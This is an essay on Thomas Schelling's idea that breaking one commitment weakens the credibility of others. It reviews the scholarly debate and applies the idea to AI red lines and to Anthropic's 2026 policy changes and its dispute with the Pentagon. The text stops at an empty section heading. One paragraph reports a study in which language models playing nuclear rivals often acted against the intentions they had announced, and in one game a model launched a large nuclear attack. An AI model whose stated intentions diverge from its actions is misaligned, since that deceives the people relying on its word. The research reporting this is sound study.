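# Schelling's interdependence of commitments and AI red lines

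## Schelling's argument that commitments depend on one another

The interdependence of commitments is an idea from the theory of deterrence, the study of how one party keeps another from acting by threatening consequences. It holds that when a country keeps or breaks one commitment, others revise how much they believe the rest. A commitment here is a stated or implied undertaking to act in a certain way, which a country makes so that others will rely on it or be deterred by it. Its credibility is how likely others think the country is to carry it out. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he was writing about American promises to fight for places such as West Berlin. Companies and governments now announce limits on artificial intelligence, or "red lines",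 which they say they will not cross or will not let others cross. Schelling's argument raises the question of whether giving up one of these red lines makes the others less credible.

Schelling came to the subject through negotiation rather than war. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, recounts that he joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, in 1948 and spent his years in government mostly on negotiations. His association with RAND, a research institute close to the US military, began only in 1957. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how one party to a negotiation can make the other believe something, and answered that the surest way is to make it true. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I will go no higher" does not help if the seller knows that he would.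 But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, which exceeds what the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Few people can place such a bet, so they often have to rely on reputation instead. A union that bargains with many employers can point to the other negotiations that a concession would spoil, while a management with one plant and one union has no comparable argument. An insurance company threatens a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver does, because it has later accidents to think about. This works only if others can see the offer and the outcome, since otherwise no reputation is at stake. In its earliest form, then, the interdependence of commitments was a source of strength, because the party with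 more to lose in other disputes was less likely to concede in the current one.

### Threats that others doubt

Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment* by observing that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Similarly, when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had weighed whether this was the right policy, but declaring war on Germany over Poland was a decision that a government could have made the other way. As a "very tentative" approximation, Schelling puts the dividing line at the national boundary. Threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated, while a government has to work to make its threats about everywhere else credible. Military strength is not enough, because an adversary knows that a state able to fight for a distant ally may still prefer not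 to when the moment comes.

One remedy is to get into a position from which retreat is impossible. The Western garrison in Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, had 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 including allied troops, too few to stop the Red Army. But Schelling writes that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting would not end there.

The more common remedy is political. A government stakes its honour and diplomatic reputation on a response, so that failing to respond would damage both. Schelling reads the Formosa resolution of 1955 in this way. Congress passed it alongside a military agreement with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Formosa (Taiwan), and in Schelling's view it was aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc rather than at Chiang or the American public. The resolution added to the American obligation as well as announcing it. A similar resolution for every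 small piece of the world would "cheapen the currency", so this could work only so often.

### Reacting here to be believed there

In the few pages headed "The Interdependence of Commitments", Schelling explains why backing down over a small place would be so damaging. The United States, he argues, in effect tells the Soviets that it must react in one place because otherwise they would not believe that it would react in another. Soviet leaders cannot see American resolve, the willingness to accept losses in order to carry out a commitment, so they have to judge it from conduct. If they scare the Americans out of Berlin, they learn something about how the Americans would act over Formosa. The Americans therefore know that leaving Berlin would weaken deterrence everywhere else. If the Soviets understand this, they have reason to expect a fight over Berlin in the first place.

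Schelling thinks it would be bad for Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians to think Americans immoral or cowardly, but far worse for the United States to lose the belief of the Soviet and Chinese leaders. Most important is the Soviet belief that the United States will do, "elsewhere and subsequently, what we insist we will do here and now". An ally's gratitude matters little in this argument. When China attacked India in 1962, the United States had at most a slight formal commitment to help. Schelling thinks it was still nearly as bound as a treaty would have made it, because it wanted to restrain China and to preserve confidence in its deterrent role as far away as Europe. He treats the pledge as a general one, "not a debt owed to the Indians".

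Quemoy shows how little the territory itself may matter to a commitment. This small island off the Chinese mainland stayed in Nationalist hands after Chiang lost the civil war, for reasons unrelated to American policy, and Washington might have preferred it to fall in 1949. By 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the United States could not risk leaving it under duress. Chiang had meanwhile moved many of his best troops there, where they could not easily escape under fire, which left the United States to rescue him. Schelling remarks in a footnote that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island. An earthquake would have removed the same territory without changing what anyone believed about American resolve.

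Schelling then takes an extreme case, in which the Soviets seize California and the United States does nothing. The United States could not then persuade them that Oregon, Florida or Maine "cannot be had under the same principle". Nor could it credibly announce that it would fight at the Mississippi, though Schelling grants that the river is slightly less implausible than any other line nearby. If it then fought in full force for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because they had reasonably taken the surrender of California as permission, and the United States would be at fault for not recognising what it was conceding.

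Schelling calls the California example "a bit of fantasy", but it contains the most exact part of his claim. Yielding California would be so damaging because it belongs to a class of things that the United States had always said it would protect, and once the adversary had taken one of them, there would be no natural place to stop. Carry-over, meaning how much a change in one of an actor's commitments changes another, should therefore depend on whether observers put the two in the same class. The passage gives no reason to expect that every retreat damages every commitment equally. For places abroad, the United States has to give them "some of the status of California".

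No government can "identify" with another country, in Schelling's sense, on its own. To identify with Pakistan, the United States would have to convince the Soviets so thoroughly of the connection that they would lose respect for its other commitments if it failed Pakistan. The United States would have to know they would lose that respect, and the Soviets would have to know that it knew. The commitment consists of these expectations, which neither side fully controls. Schelling doubts that any number of treaties over the next ten years could link the United States to Pakistan as closely as to Britain.

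A state's adversary can even give it such a commitment and get nothing in return. For a decade Western officials and commentators spoke of China and the Soviet Union as one bloc. Schelling warns that if the West always treats China as a Soviet California, "we tend to make it so." By doing this, the West tells Moscow that it will see Soviet inaction over China as a retreat, which obliges Moscow to act.

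### The price of leaving

A country therefore cannot cancel a commitment just by declaring it over. In 1958, Dulles could not simply have announced that Quemoy was not worth fighting over and that the defence perimeter would be neater without it. *The Art of Commitment* argues that a commitment that could be cancelled this way would have been "worthless in the first place". Governments attach their honour to a promise so that it will be hard to abandon at short notice. Abandoning it anyway leads to "the discrediting of other commitments that one would still like to be credited".

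Schelling's cases suggest that this damage varies. The United States had a vague obligation over East Berlin, and after the Wall went up it had to argue that nobody had violated its essential rights. Schelling thinks diplomatic preparation could have made this less embarrassing. In Hungary in 1956 the West had little obligation and did nothing, and still "the cost was not zero". An opponent can also increase the damage. From 1958 China kept up just enough military pressure on Quemoy to make any American withdrawal look like flight.

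Schelling's most extreme example of the damage done by abandoning a commitment comes from ancient Spain, in a footnote taken from Livy's history of the war with Hannibal. Rome had declined to defend its ally, the town of Saguntum, and Hannibal destroyed it. When Roman envoys later asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, to join them against Carthage, the eldest of the Volciani advised them to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. The story does not quite fit with the pages on Berlin, because the audience that matters there is the enemy, while here it is a possible ally deciding whether Rome's protection is worth having.

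Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Selling Schelling Short*, argue that readers have applied Schelling's claim too broadly. They think it fits best when the same two rivals expect to face each other repeatedly, as the superpowers did, so that each concession is part of one long negotiation. The Berlin passage supports this reading, but the examples of Saguntum and India suggest that Schelling also had wider audiences in mind, though he says much less about how they would reason. He also doesn't measure how much credibility carries over from one commitment to another, or give systematic evidence of what Soviet leaders inferred. Political scientists have since disputed whether adversaries judge one another by past conduct at all.

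### Face, and when to risk it

In the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling calls the interdependence of a country's commitments "face". He concedes that face can be a frivolous thing to protect when it means pride, but he uses the word in a more serious sense, to mean a country's reputation for action, or what other governments expect it to do. He considers face in this sense one of the few things worth fighting over. He writes that the United States lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face, and that "it was undoubtedly worth it".

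Schelling's next paragraph sets limits, which Harvey and Mitton complain that critics who quote the line about Korea tend to leave out. He writes that the value of face "is not absolute", so being worth some risk does not make it worth the risk on every occasion. He says a government should not let its face become attached to an unworthy enterprise. It should also help detach the adversary's face from a dispute where it can, because if backing down would be too damaging for one side, that side has to hope the other can do it. Schelling gives no rule for telling a worthy enterprise from an unworthy one, and his warning comes too late for a government already caught in a commitment.

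Fontaine relates that in 1969, during the Vietnam War, the political scientist Franklin Weinstein distinguished commitments that rest on a country's present interests in a place from those it keeps as a symbol of its dedication elsewhere. He linked the symbolic kind to Schelling and warned that a nation could go only so far in honouring irrational commitments before the policy stopped being rational. In May 1970, after President Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia, Schelling led a group of Harvard professors to the White House to tell Henry Kissinger that they had lost confidence in the administration's foreign policy. In Fontaine's interpretation, Schelling had based interdependence on the moral principle that aggression is impermissible, and the invasion turned his argument into an excuse for aggression.

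### Three kinds of AI red line

An AI red line is a stated limit on building or using AI that no one may cross. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives examples: AI systems must not copy themselves without authorisation, break into computer systems or help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction. The group separates unacceptable uses, which are limits on people, from unacceptable behaviours, which are limits on the systems whatever a user requests. It wants red lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal, applying "consistently across contexts, geographies and times". Universality resembles Schelling's California example, since an exception in one place raises the question of why the line should hold in another.

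That division sorts red lines by what they forbid. Applying Schelling's argument requires sorting them instead by who made the commitment and who must believe it, which gives three kinds.

A government may threaten to cut off a rival state's supply of chips, or do something worse, if the rival builds a certain kind of system. The rival is the one that has to believe the threat, because it is the one that might cross the line. Schelling wrote about commitments of this kind. In Berlin, Formosa and Quemoy, the United States promised to respond if another party made a move, and hoped it would never have to.

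An AI company may pledge restraint by promising not to release a model above some level of capability until it has certain safeguards. The company will be tempted to break this promise whenever doing so would benefit it, even if no adversary has acted. Those who must believe the promise include the public, regulators who might otherwise write rules of their own, and competitors who will hold back only if they expect the company to do so. *The Art of Commitment* touches on promises like this in a footnote, which cites Roger Fisher's proposal to write disarmament obligations into each country's domestic law so that each government enforces them against itself. Schelling's own examples there are about fighting, such as a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order.

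A company may sell access to its AI system but forbid the buyer to use it for, say, mass surveillance. For the refusal to hold, that buyer and every other buyer who would ask for the same exception must believe that pressing harder will not help. The chapter on deterrence barely covers this, but in the 1956 essay Schelling lists the familiar defence "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" among the uses of reputation. His condition about publicity also applies here. If an exception would stay secret, granting it would not weaken the company's position with other customers, and the buyer knows that.

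With all three kinds, giving way can also set a precedent, which is easy to confuse with carry-over. Carry-over is the doubt people may feel about a company's remaining limits after it drops one. The company sets a precedent if other companies then drop their own limits, or expect to get away with doing so. Verdier and Voeten (2014), in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, similarly distinguish precedent from reputation as a reason why states obey customary law, the rules that grow out of what states do rather than out of treaties. A state may comply because its own breach would weaken a norm it values, whatever the breach did to its reputation. *Precedent and Custom* (2015), a reply to their article, quotes their view that great powers are "often explicitly concerned with the precedential impact" of their decisions.

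The two effects can occur separately. A company with only one red line has no others for anyone to doubt, but by abandoning it the company may show the whole industry that dropping a red line has few consequences. So if competitors follow a company in dropping a limit, that is evidence that the company set a precedent, but it doesn't show whether anyone has stopped believing the company will keep its remaining limits.

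## How far backing down on one commitment weakens the others

A small model helps show what the size of carry-over depends on, and when carry-over would justify keeping a commitment that is not worth keeping for its own sake. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

### A worked example

Suppose an actor has made two costly commitments, A and B, and observers are unsure of its resolve. They think there is a 60% chance that it is firm, in which case it keeps a costly commitment 90% of the time. Otherwise it is soft and keeps one 30% of the time. Before anything happens, they expect it to keep B with probability

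0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The actor then breaks A. Firm actors do this 10% of the time and soft ones 70%, so observers now think it is probably soft. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, puts the chance that it is firm at

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.18.

The chance that the actor will keep B falls to 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41. If it had kept A instead, the chance that it is firm would have risen to 0.54 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82, and the chance of keeping B to 0.79.

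This assumes that both commitments depend on the same resolve. Suppose observers think that is true in only one case in five, and that otherwise they learn nothing about B from A. Breaking A then lowers B's credibility only to 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.61.

A breach is also weaker evidence that an actor is soft if the commitment was so hard to keep that even firm actors often abandon it. If firm actors keep A half the time and soft ones 20% of the time, an actor that breaks A has a 0.30 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.48 chance of being firm, and the chance that it will keep B falls to 0.59.

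The actor should honour commitment A if A's own value, plus the value of the credibility this preserves for its other commitments, exceeds the loss from honouring it. Suppose A is worth 2, honouring it means a loss of 10, and the actor has five other commitments, each worth 8 if observers fully believe it. Under full carry-over, honouring A leaves each of the five 38.5 percentage points more credible than yielding would. That preserves 5 × 8 × 0.385 = 15.4, which brings the total benefit to 17.4, so the actor should honour A.

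| Assumption | B after A is broken | B after A is kept | Credibility saved | A's value plus credibility saved (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same resolve governs A and B | 41% | 79% | 15.4 | 17.4: stand |
| It does so in one case in five | 61% | 69% | 3.1 | 5.1: yield |
| Even firm actors often abandon A | 59% | 77% | 7.3 | 9.3: yield |

With these values, the actor should stand firm only if the same resolve governs A and B in slightly more than half of cases. Real decisions have rested on this kind of calculation. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 US Defense Department memo that attributed 70% of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, so most of the case for the war depended on a quantity that nobody had measured.

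The rule also assumes that honouring A leaves the actor just as able to honour B. But if a war over A uses up troops needed for B, observers may become more confident that the actor is willing to fight for B and less confident that it can. Yielding on A may then be the better way to protect B.

### Whether adversaries look at the past

The political scientist Daryl Press thinks backing down on one commitment does almost nothing to weaken the others, at least during crises. In a statement on Dartmouth's website, he says that others will believe a country's threats if it has the power to carry them out and an interest in doing so, "even if the country has bluffed in the past". Press used the crises over Munich in 1938–39, Berlin in 1958–61 and Cuba in 1962 to test whether leaders judge a threat by the adversary's record or by its present strength and the interests at stake. *Selling Schelling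 Short* reports his finding that leaders never referred to an adversary's past behaviour when they assessed its current threat. These cases should have favoured Schelling's view, because the same opponents met repeatedly.

Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology. People can explain an action by the situation or by the person's character, and only an explanation by character helps them predict what that person will do in a different situation. Mercer argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances, so the adversary gets no reputation for weakness. When the adversary stands firm, which the leaders did not want, they attribute it to character. In the worked example, B would stay at 66% after a breach of A but still rise to 79% after A is kept. Standing firm would save 5.2, for a total of 7.2, and the actor should yield.

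Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think these critics' method can miss the influence of past retreats. A leader who says an opponent "has little interest in this island" may have learned that from the opponent's earlier retreats without mentioning them. Once a crisis begins, troop movements and diplomacy provide fresher evidence, so the past should matter most earlier, when a state is deciding whether to start a crisis. Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia, where Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects, that Britain would negotiate. A study that began with the invasion would miss this reasoning. Britain fought, so the example also shows that such an inference can be wrong.

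They tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, which ranged from threats of force to war. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad-reputation score if it had yielded without using force, and reduced the score by a tenth of its starting value each year until it reached zero. After they controlled for factors such as military capability and the number of recent disputes, a country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries with no military victory in the past decade were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the year before. When they left out the country that had won the concession, the increase in the likelihood of a challenge after yielding fell from over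 100% to about 60%, which suggests that third parties also responded, but less strongly.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's measure of reputation in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), an essay for the website War on the Rocks. They define reputation as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record who won and who lost each dispute. She thinks they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes have fewer of them. To conclude anything about reputation, they would have to assume that every government drew the same lesson from each dispute, when even the parties often disagree about who won.

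This criticism is fair, because the study did not measure beliefs. However, weakness alone hardly explains one of its results. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. If yielding merely marked a country as weak, it should have invited challenges of every kind. Still, rivals might keep returning to an unsettled border whatever they think of the other side's resolve.

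Pfundstein Chamberlain found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour. Yet since the end of the Cold War, such threats have failed more often than not. A perfect record therefore does not guarantee success, but with no broken threats in the sample, her evidence cannot show how much harm breaking one would do. She argues that in 2003 Saddam Hussein believed the Americans would attack but doubted that they would accept the losses needed to overthrow him. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo trace this doubt to past American conduct, including the withdrawals from Lebanon after 1983 and Somalia after 1993. On this account, Saddam learned from the record about America's tolerance for casualties, not about whether it carries out its threats. The worked example is therefore too crude in treating both as a single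 trait called "firmness".

Archives seldom record what a leader inferred from a rival's past behavior, but language models can write out their reasoning at every turn. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns. On each turn a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, and its rival could compare the two. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announced intentions 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's matched 50% of the time. The models relied heavily on these records. In games without a deadline, rivals learned that GPT-5.2 kept to its signals of restraint and concluded that they could safely escalate. In one game with a deadline, Gemini cited the gaps between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 chose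 a large nuclear one. These results are weak evidence about governments. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and some included the warning that backing down risked a cascade of defections, which is the belief under dispute. The models were also trained on human writing, including Cold War strategy, so they may have been repeating Schelling's theory rather than testing it. And each record came from a single contest with one rival, so the games did not test whether backing down on one commitment weakens separate ones.

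### Which commitments move together

According to the review *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), scholars were moving towards agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions, but still had little to say about the observer's psychology. The practical problem is to work out which commitments an observer will group together.

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state breaks a treaty when the burden of complying outweighs the benefit. The breach is therefore evidence of whether the state will keep another agreement only if similar pressures affect the burden of both, and if the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. As a result, states have separate reputations for separate subjects. The United States, for example, was behind on its United Nations dues while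 paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation planned around its record with that organisation.

Because of the condition about value, breaking an important agreement casts doubt on lesser ones, but breaking a minor one does little to weaken confidence in those that matter more. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policy maker lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that the incident made any German official wonder whether the United States would still defend Germany. By the same logic, losing Quemoy should have done little damage to the credibility of American promises in Europe, contrary to what Schelling feared. Small allies have more reason to worry, because they may be worth no more to their protector than the ally it has just abandoned.

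Downs and Jones wrote about states, but their conditions can be extended to AI companies. If a company drops a safety promise because a competitor is overtaking it, observers have reason to doubt its other promises that would slow it down, but less reason to doubt promises that wouldn't. Downs and Jones also expect a new state to have one broad reputation until others have seen how its conduct varies by subject. AI companies have short records, so breaking one promise may cast doubt on more of their other promises than it would for a long-established state.

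Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that a breach of one commitment does not always affect another more when the two have more in common, although the worked example implies that it does. In her model, a state faces two disputes in turn, and its hidden willingness to fight may change between them. If it changes too easily, other states can't learn anything about the second dispute from the first. If it hardly changes, a weak state knows that it will still be weak in the second dispute, so it has a great deal to lose by revealing this in the first. It will refuse any offer the challenger is willing to make, and standing firm no longer distinguishes strong states from weak ones. Reputations form when willingness to fight changes somewhat between disputes, but not too easily.

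Sartori applies similar reasoning to Korea, the war Schelling thought worth fighting for America's reputation. If American leaders expected larger crises in Europe, even an irresolute government would have had a strong reason to fight in Korea, so fighting there would have done little to show that the United States was resolute.

States can also limit carry-over by wording their commitments flexibly. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments very rarely bind themselves in the way Schelling described, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language about when a member must fight and that, given this language, no member has clearly violated one. He also finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not station small forces in Europe in order to tie their own hands, which contradicts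 Schelling's reading of the Berlin garrison. Flexible wording works much like an escape clause, a condition written in advance under which a commitment no longer holds. A state that stays out of a war under such wording has not clearly broken its word, so others have less reason to doubt its remaining promises. However, the flexible wording also gives them less reason to rely on the promise in the first place.

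### The Syrian red line

On 20 August 2012, President Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war was "a red line for us" and would have "enormous consequences". A year later, the Syrian military killed about 1,400 people by attacking rebel areas around Ghouta, near Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin. Senators including John McCain and Lindsey Graham argued that inaction would erode America's reputation with adversaries everywhere. Opponents of air strikes replied that research by Press, Mercer and others had disproved this. Obama threatened strikes but did not carry them out, and President Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroy its stockpile.

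Observers could take this as either a broken commitment or a kept one. No attack followed, but Obama had never said what the consequences would be, and the threat achieved something. *Selling Schelling Short* counts the outcome as a success that preserved American credibility with Assad. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the case could support either reading. In the worked example, a broken commitment would lower B to 41% and a kept one would raise it to 79%, so we can't use the case to measure how much a breach weakens other commitments until people agree on whether there was one.

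Assad's later conduct is the best place to look for an effect, since the adversary and the issue stayed the same. In December 2014, the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban reported compelling evidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in Syria. Witnesses described helicopters, which pointed to the government. Chlorine has industrial uses and was not among the weapons Syria had to give up. The deal removed the declared stockpile but did not end chemical attacks, and it is unclear whether Assad doubted American resolve or had found a gap in the agreement.

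Many people claimed that Obama's restraint in Syria encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine in 2014. Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, who said that the two crises "had nothing to do with one another". One editor's view doesn't establish what Putin thought, but the cases differ in adversary, region and stakes, so even theories that accept carry-over predict little of it here. *Selling Schelling Short* also rejects the link to Ukraine and considers Iran a better comparison, because that dispute also involved an authoritarian government in the Middle East and weapons of mass destruction.

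The article argues that the Syria debate also misread Schelling. Press, Mercer and others had tested a theory in which past conduct alone determines credibility, while Schelling treated staking one's reputation as a bargaining tactic. The tactic can work today even if later opponents ignore what happened, although a negotiator who keeps conceding becomes harder to believe. This defends Schelling's writing on bargaining well, but it is less convincing for the passages on Berlin and Formosa, which depend on what Soviet leaders would infer.

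Womack, in *Contra Schelling* (2025), raises a different objection, which applies even if carry-over is large. Womack argues that Schelling assumed that strategy means bargaining against an opponent, that security outranks other dealings between states, and that the United States dominates its own camp. Countries now have many partners and can resist or hedge, so coercing one of them can damage relations with the rest. For example, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 arguably created openings for Iran. The decision rule above leaves out such losses. Under full carry-over, standing firm on A had a net benefit of 7.4, which a loss of 1.5 in each of five other relationships would outweigh. Womack does not estimate how large the losses usually are, so the objection gives governments a reason to count them but does not show that standing firm is generally a mistake.

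## AI companies that kept or dropped their own limits

On 24 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Two days later, under threat of punishment from the Pentagon, it refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Many of the same people watched both decisions, so their reactions offer some evidence of whether seeing a company abandon one commitment makes people doubt the rest.

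### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the original promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

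Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

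Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer use tests to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but it could not show from these results that they were dangerous either. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. One company alone might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. RAND had judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

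In place of the promise, Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and will grade itself on them, but it says they are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May.

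Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued for the change. He says he always expected the first version to need a thorough revision, and that its main purpose was to push companies to work harder on safeguards and to try out rules that governments could later impose on everyone, not to bring about a voluntary pause. Because governments have shown little interest, he thinks a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and some of its rivals would welcome the opportunity. He also thinks the promise distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk, because employees who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold might have to halt the company's work. He doesn't rule out a lone pause, but he objects to promising one years before anyone can say when it would be wise.

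Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replies that people had relied on the promise. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read them. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka thinks a company has not made a commitment if it can move the lines whenever it likes.

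Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version but concedes much of this objection. He thinks the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to revise the policy, but its employees may still have led people to expect that it wouldn't.

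Habryka and Mowshowitz do not think Anthropic should have kept the promise merely because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He also points out that only public anger enforced the promise, so it makes little sense to cite that anger as a reason to stop making promises. Schelling made a similar point about Dulles and Quemoy.

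### What the critics stopped believing

The clearest sign of carry-over was an argument about the word "committed". After the release of version 3.0, Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" under the new policy to publishing certain risk reports. Habryka objected that the company had just spent much effort explaining that its policy was not a commitment. Mowshowitz thinks "intending" is the right word, and says he expects Anthropic to behave well only because he hopes it will choose to. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, called the revision an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is experimenting with different ones.

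For some critics, this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom says that in 2022 Anthropic employees reassured him that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Other critics already had little trust in the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in it. Similarly, in the previous section's numerical model, an observer who already thinks an actor is soft learns little from another breach.

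Mowshowitz also reports people concluding that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and asking why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. These people go beyond carry-over and judge AI companies as a class. That judgement makes sense if Anthropic was the company most likely to keep such a promise. People would have learned much less about other AI companies from a breach by one with a poor reputation for safety.

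These remarks all come from a small group of people who follow AI safety closely, and Mowshowitz, who collected them, agrees with many of them. The remarks show how observers can reason from one promise to another, but not whether regulators or rival companies, whose beliefs matter more for what happens next, drew the same conclusions.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's other two limits were already in its contract with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the contract's value at $200 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue. Claude was then the only leading model working on the military's classified networks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into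 its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

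Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, opposed the designation but shares some of the Pentagon's concern. As he describes the Pentagon's principle, only the Constitution and American law should constrain how the military uses technology. He says that a private company regulating the armed forces "doesn't sound quite right". The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Mowshowitz replies that it would therefore lose little by leaving the limits in place. He notes that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is only a directive, which it could reverse at any time, and that it was demanding the removal of terms it had already signed.

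Like the union in Schelling's 1956 essay, both the Pentagon and Anthropic could say that giving way would hurt them in other negotiations. The Pentagon reportedly hoped that its treatment of Anthropic would make OpenAI, Google and xAI accept the same standard, and one official said the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". If the Pentagon had accepted one supplier's limits, others might have asked for their own. Ball and Mowshowitz suggested that the Pentagon simply end the contract and hire someone else, which would have let each side keep its position and save face, in Schelling's sense.

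Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not have yielded even if it had wanted to. It had recruited staff and won business customers by presenting itself as the responsible AI company, so giving up its red lines under pressure might have lost it a very large fraction of its employees and much of its customers' trust. He compares the company to a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. The argument is plausible but untested, since Anthropic stood firm. Anthropic had also recruited people with its promise to pause, and some of them, such as Thomas, defended dropping the promise. Employees may therefore forgive a retreat when they accept the reason for it.

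Anthropic could not retreat, but this did not protect it from punishment. Before the deadline, Mowshowitz reported that prediction markets gave a 14% chance that the company would comply and a 16% chance that the government would label it a supply-chain risk. Traders believed Anthropic would refuse but underestimated the Pentagon's response.

### What the courts decided

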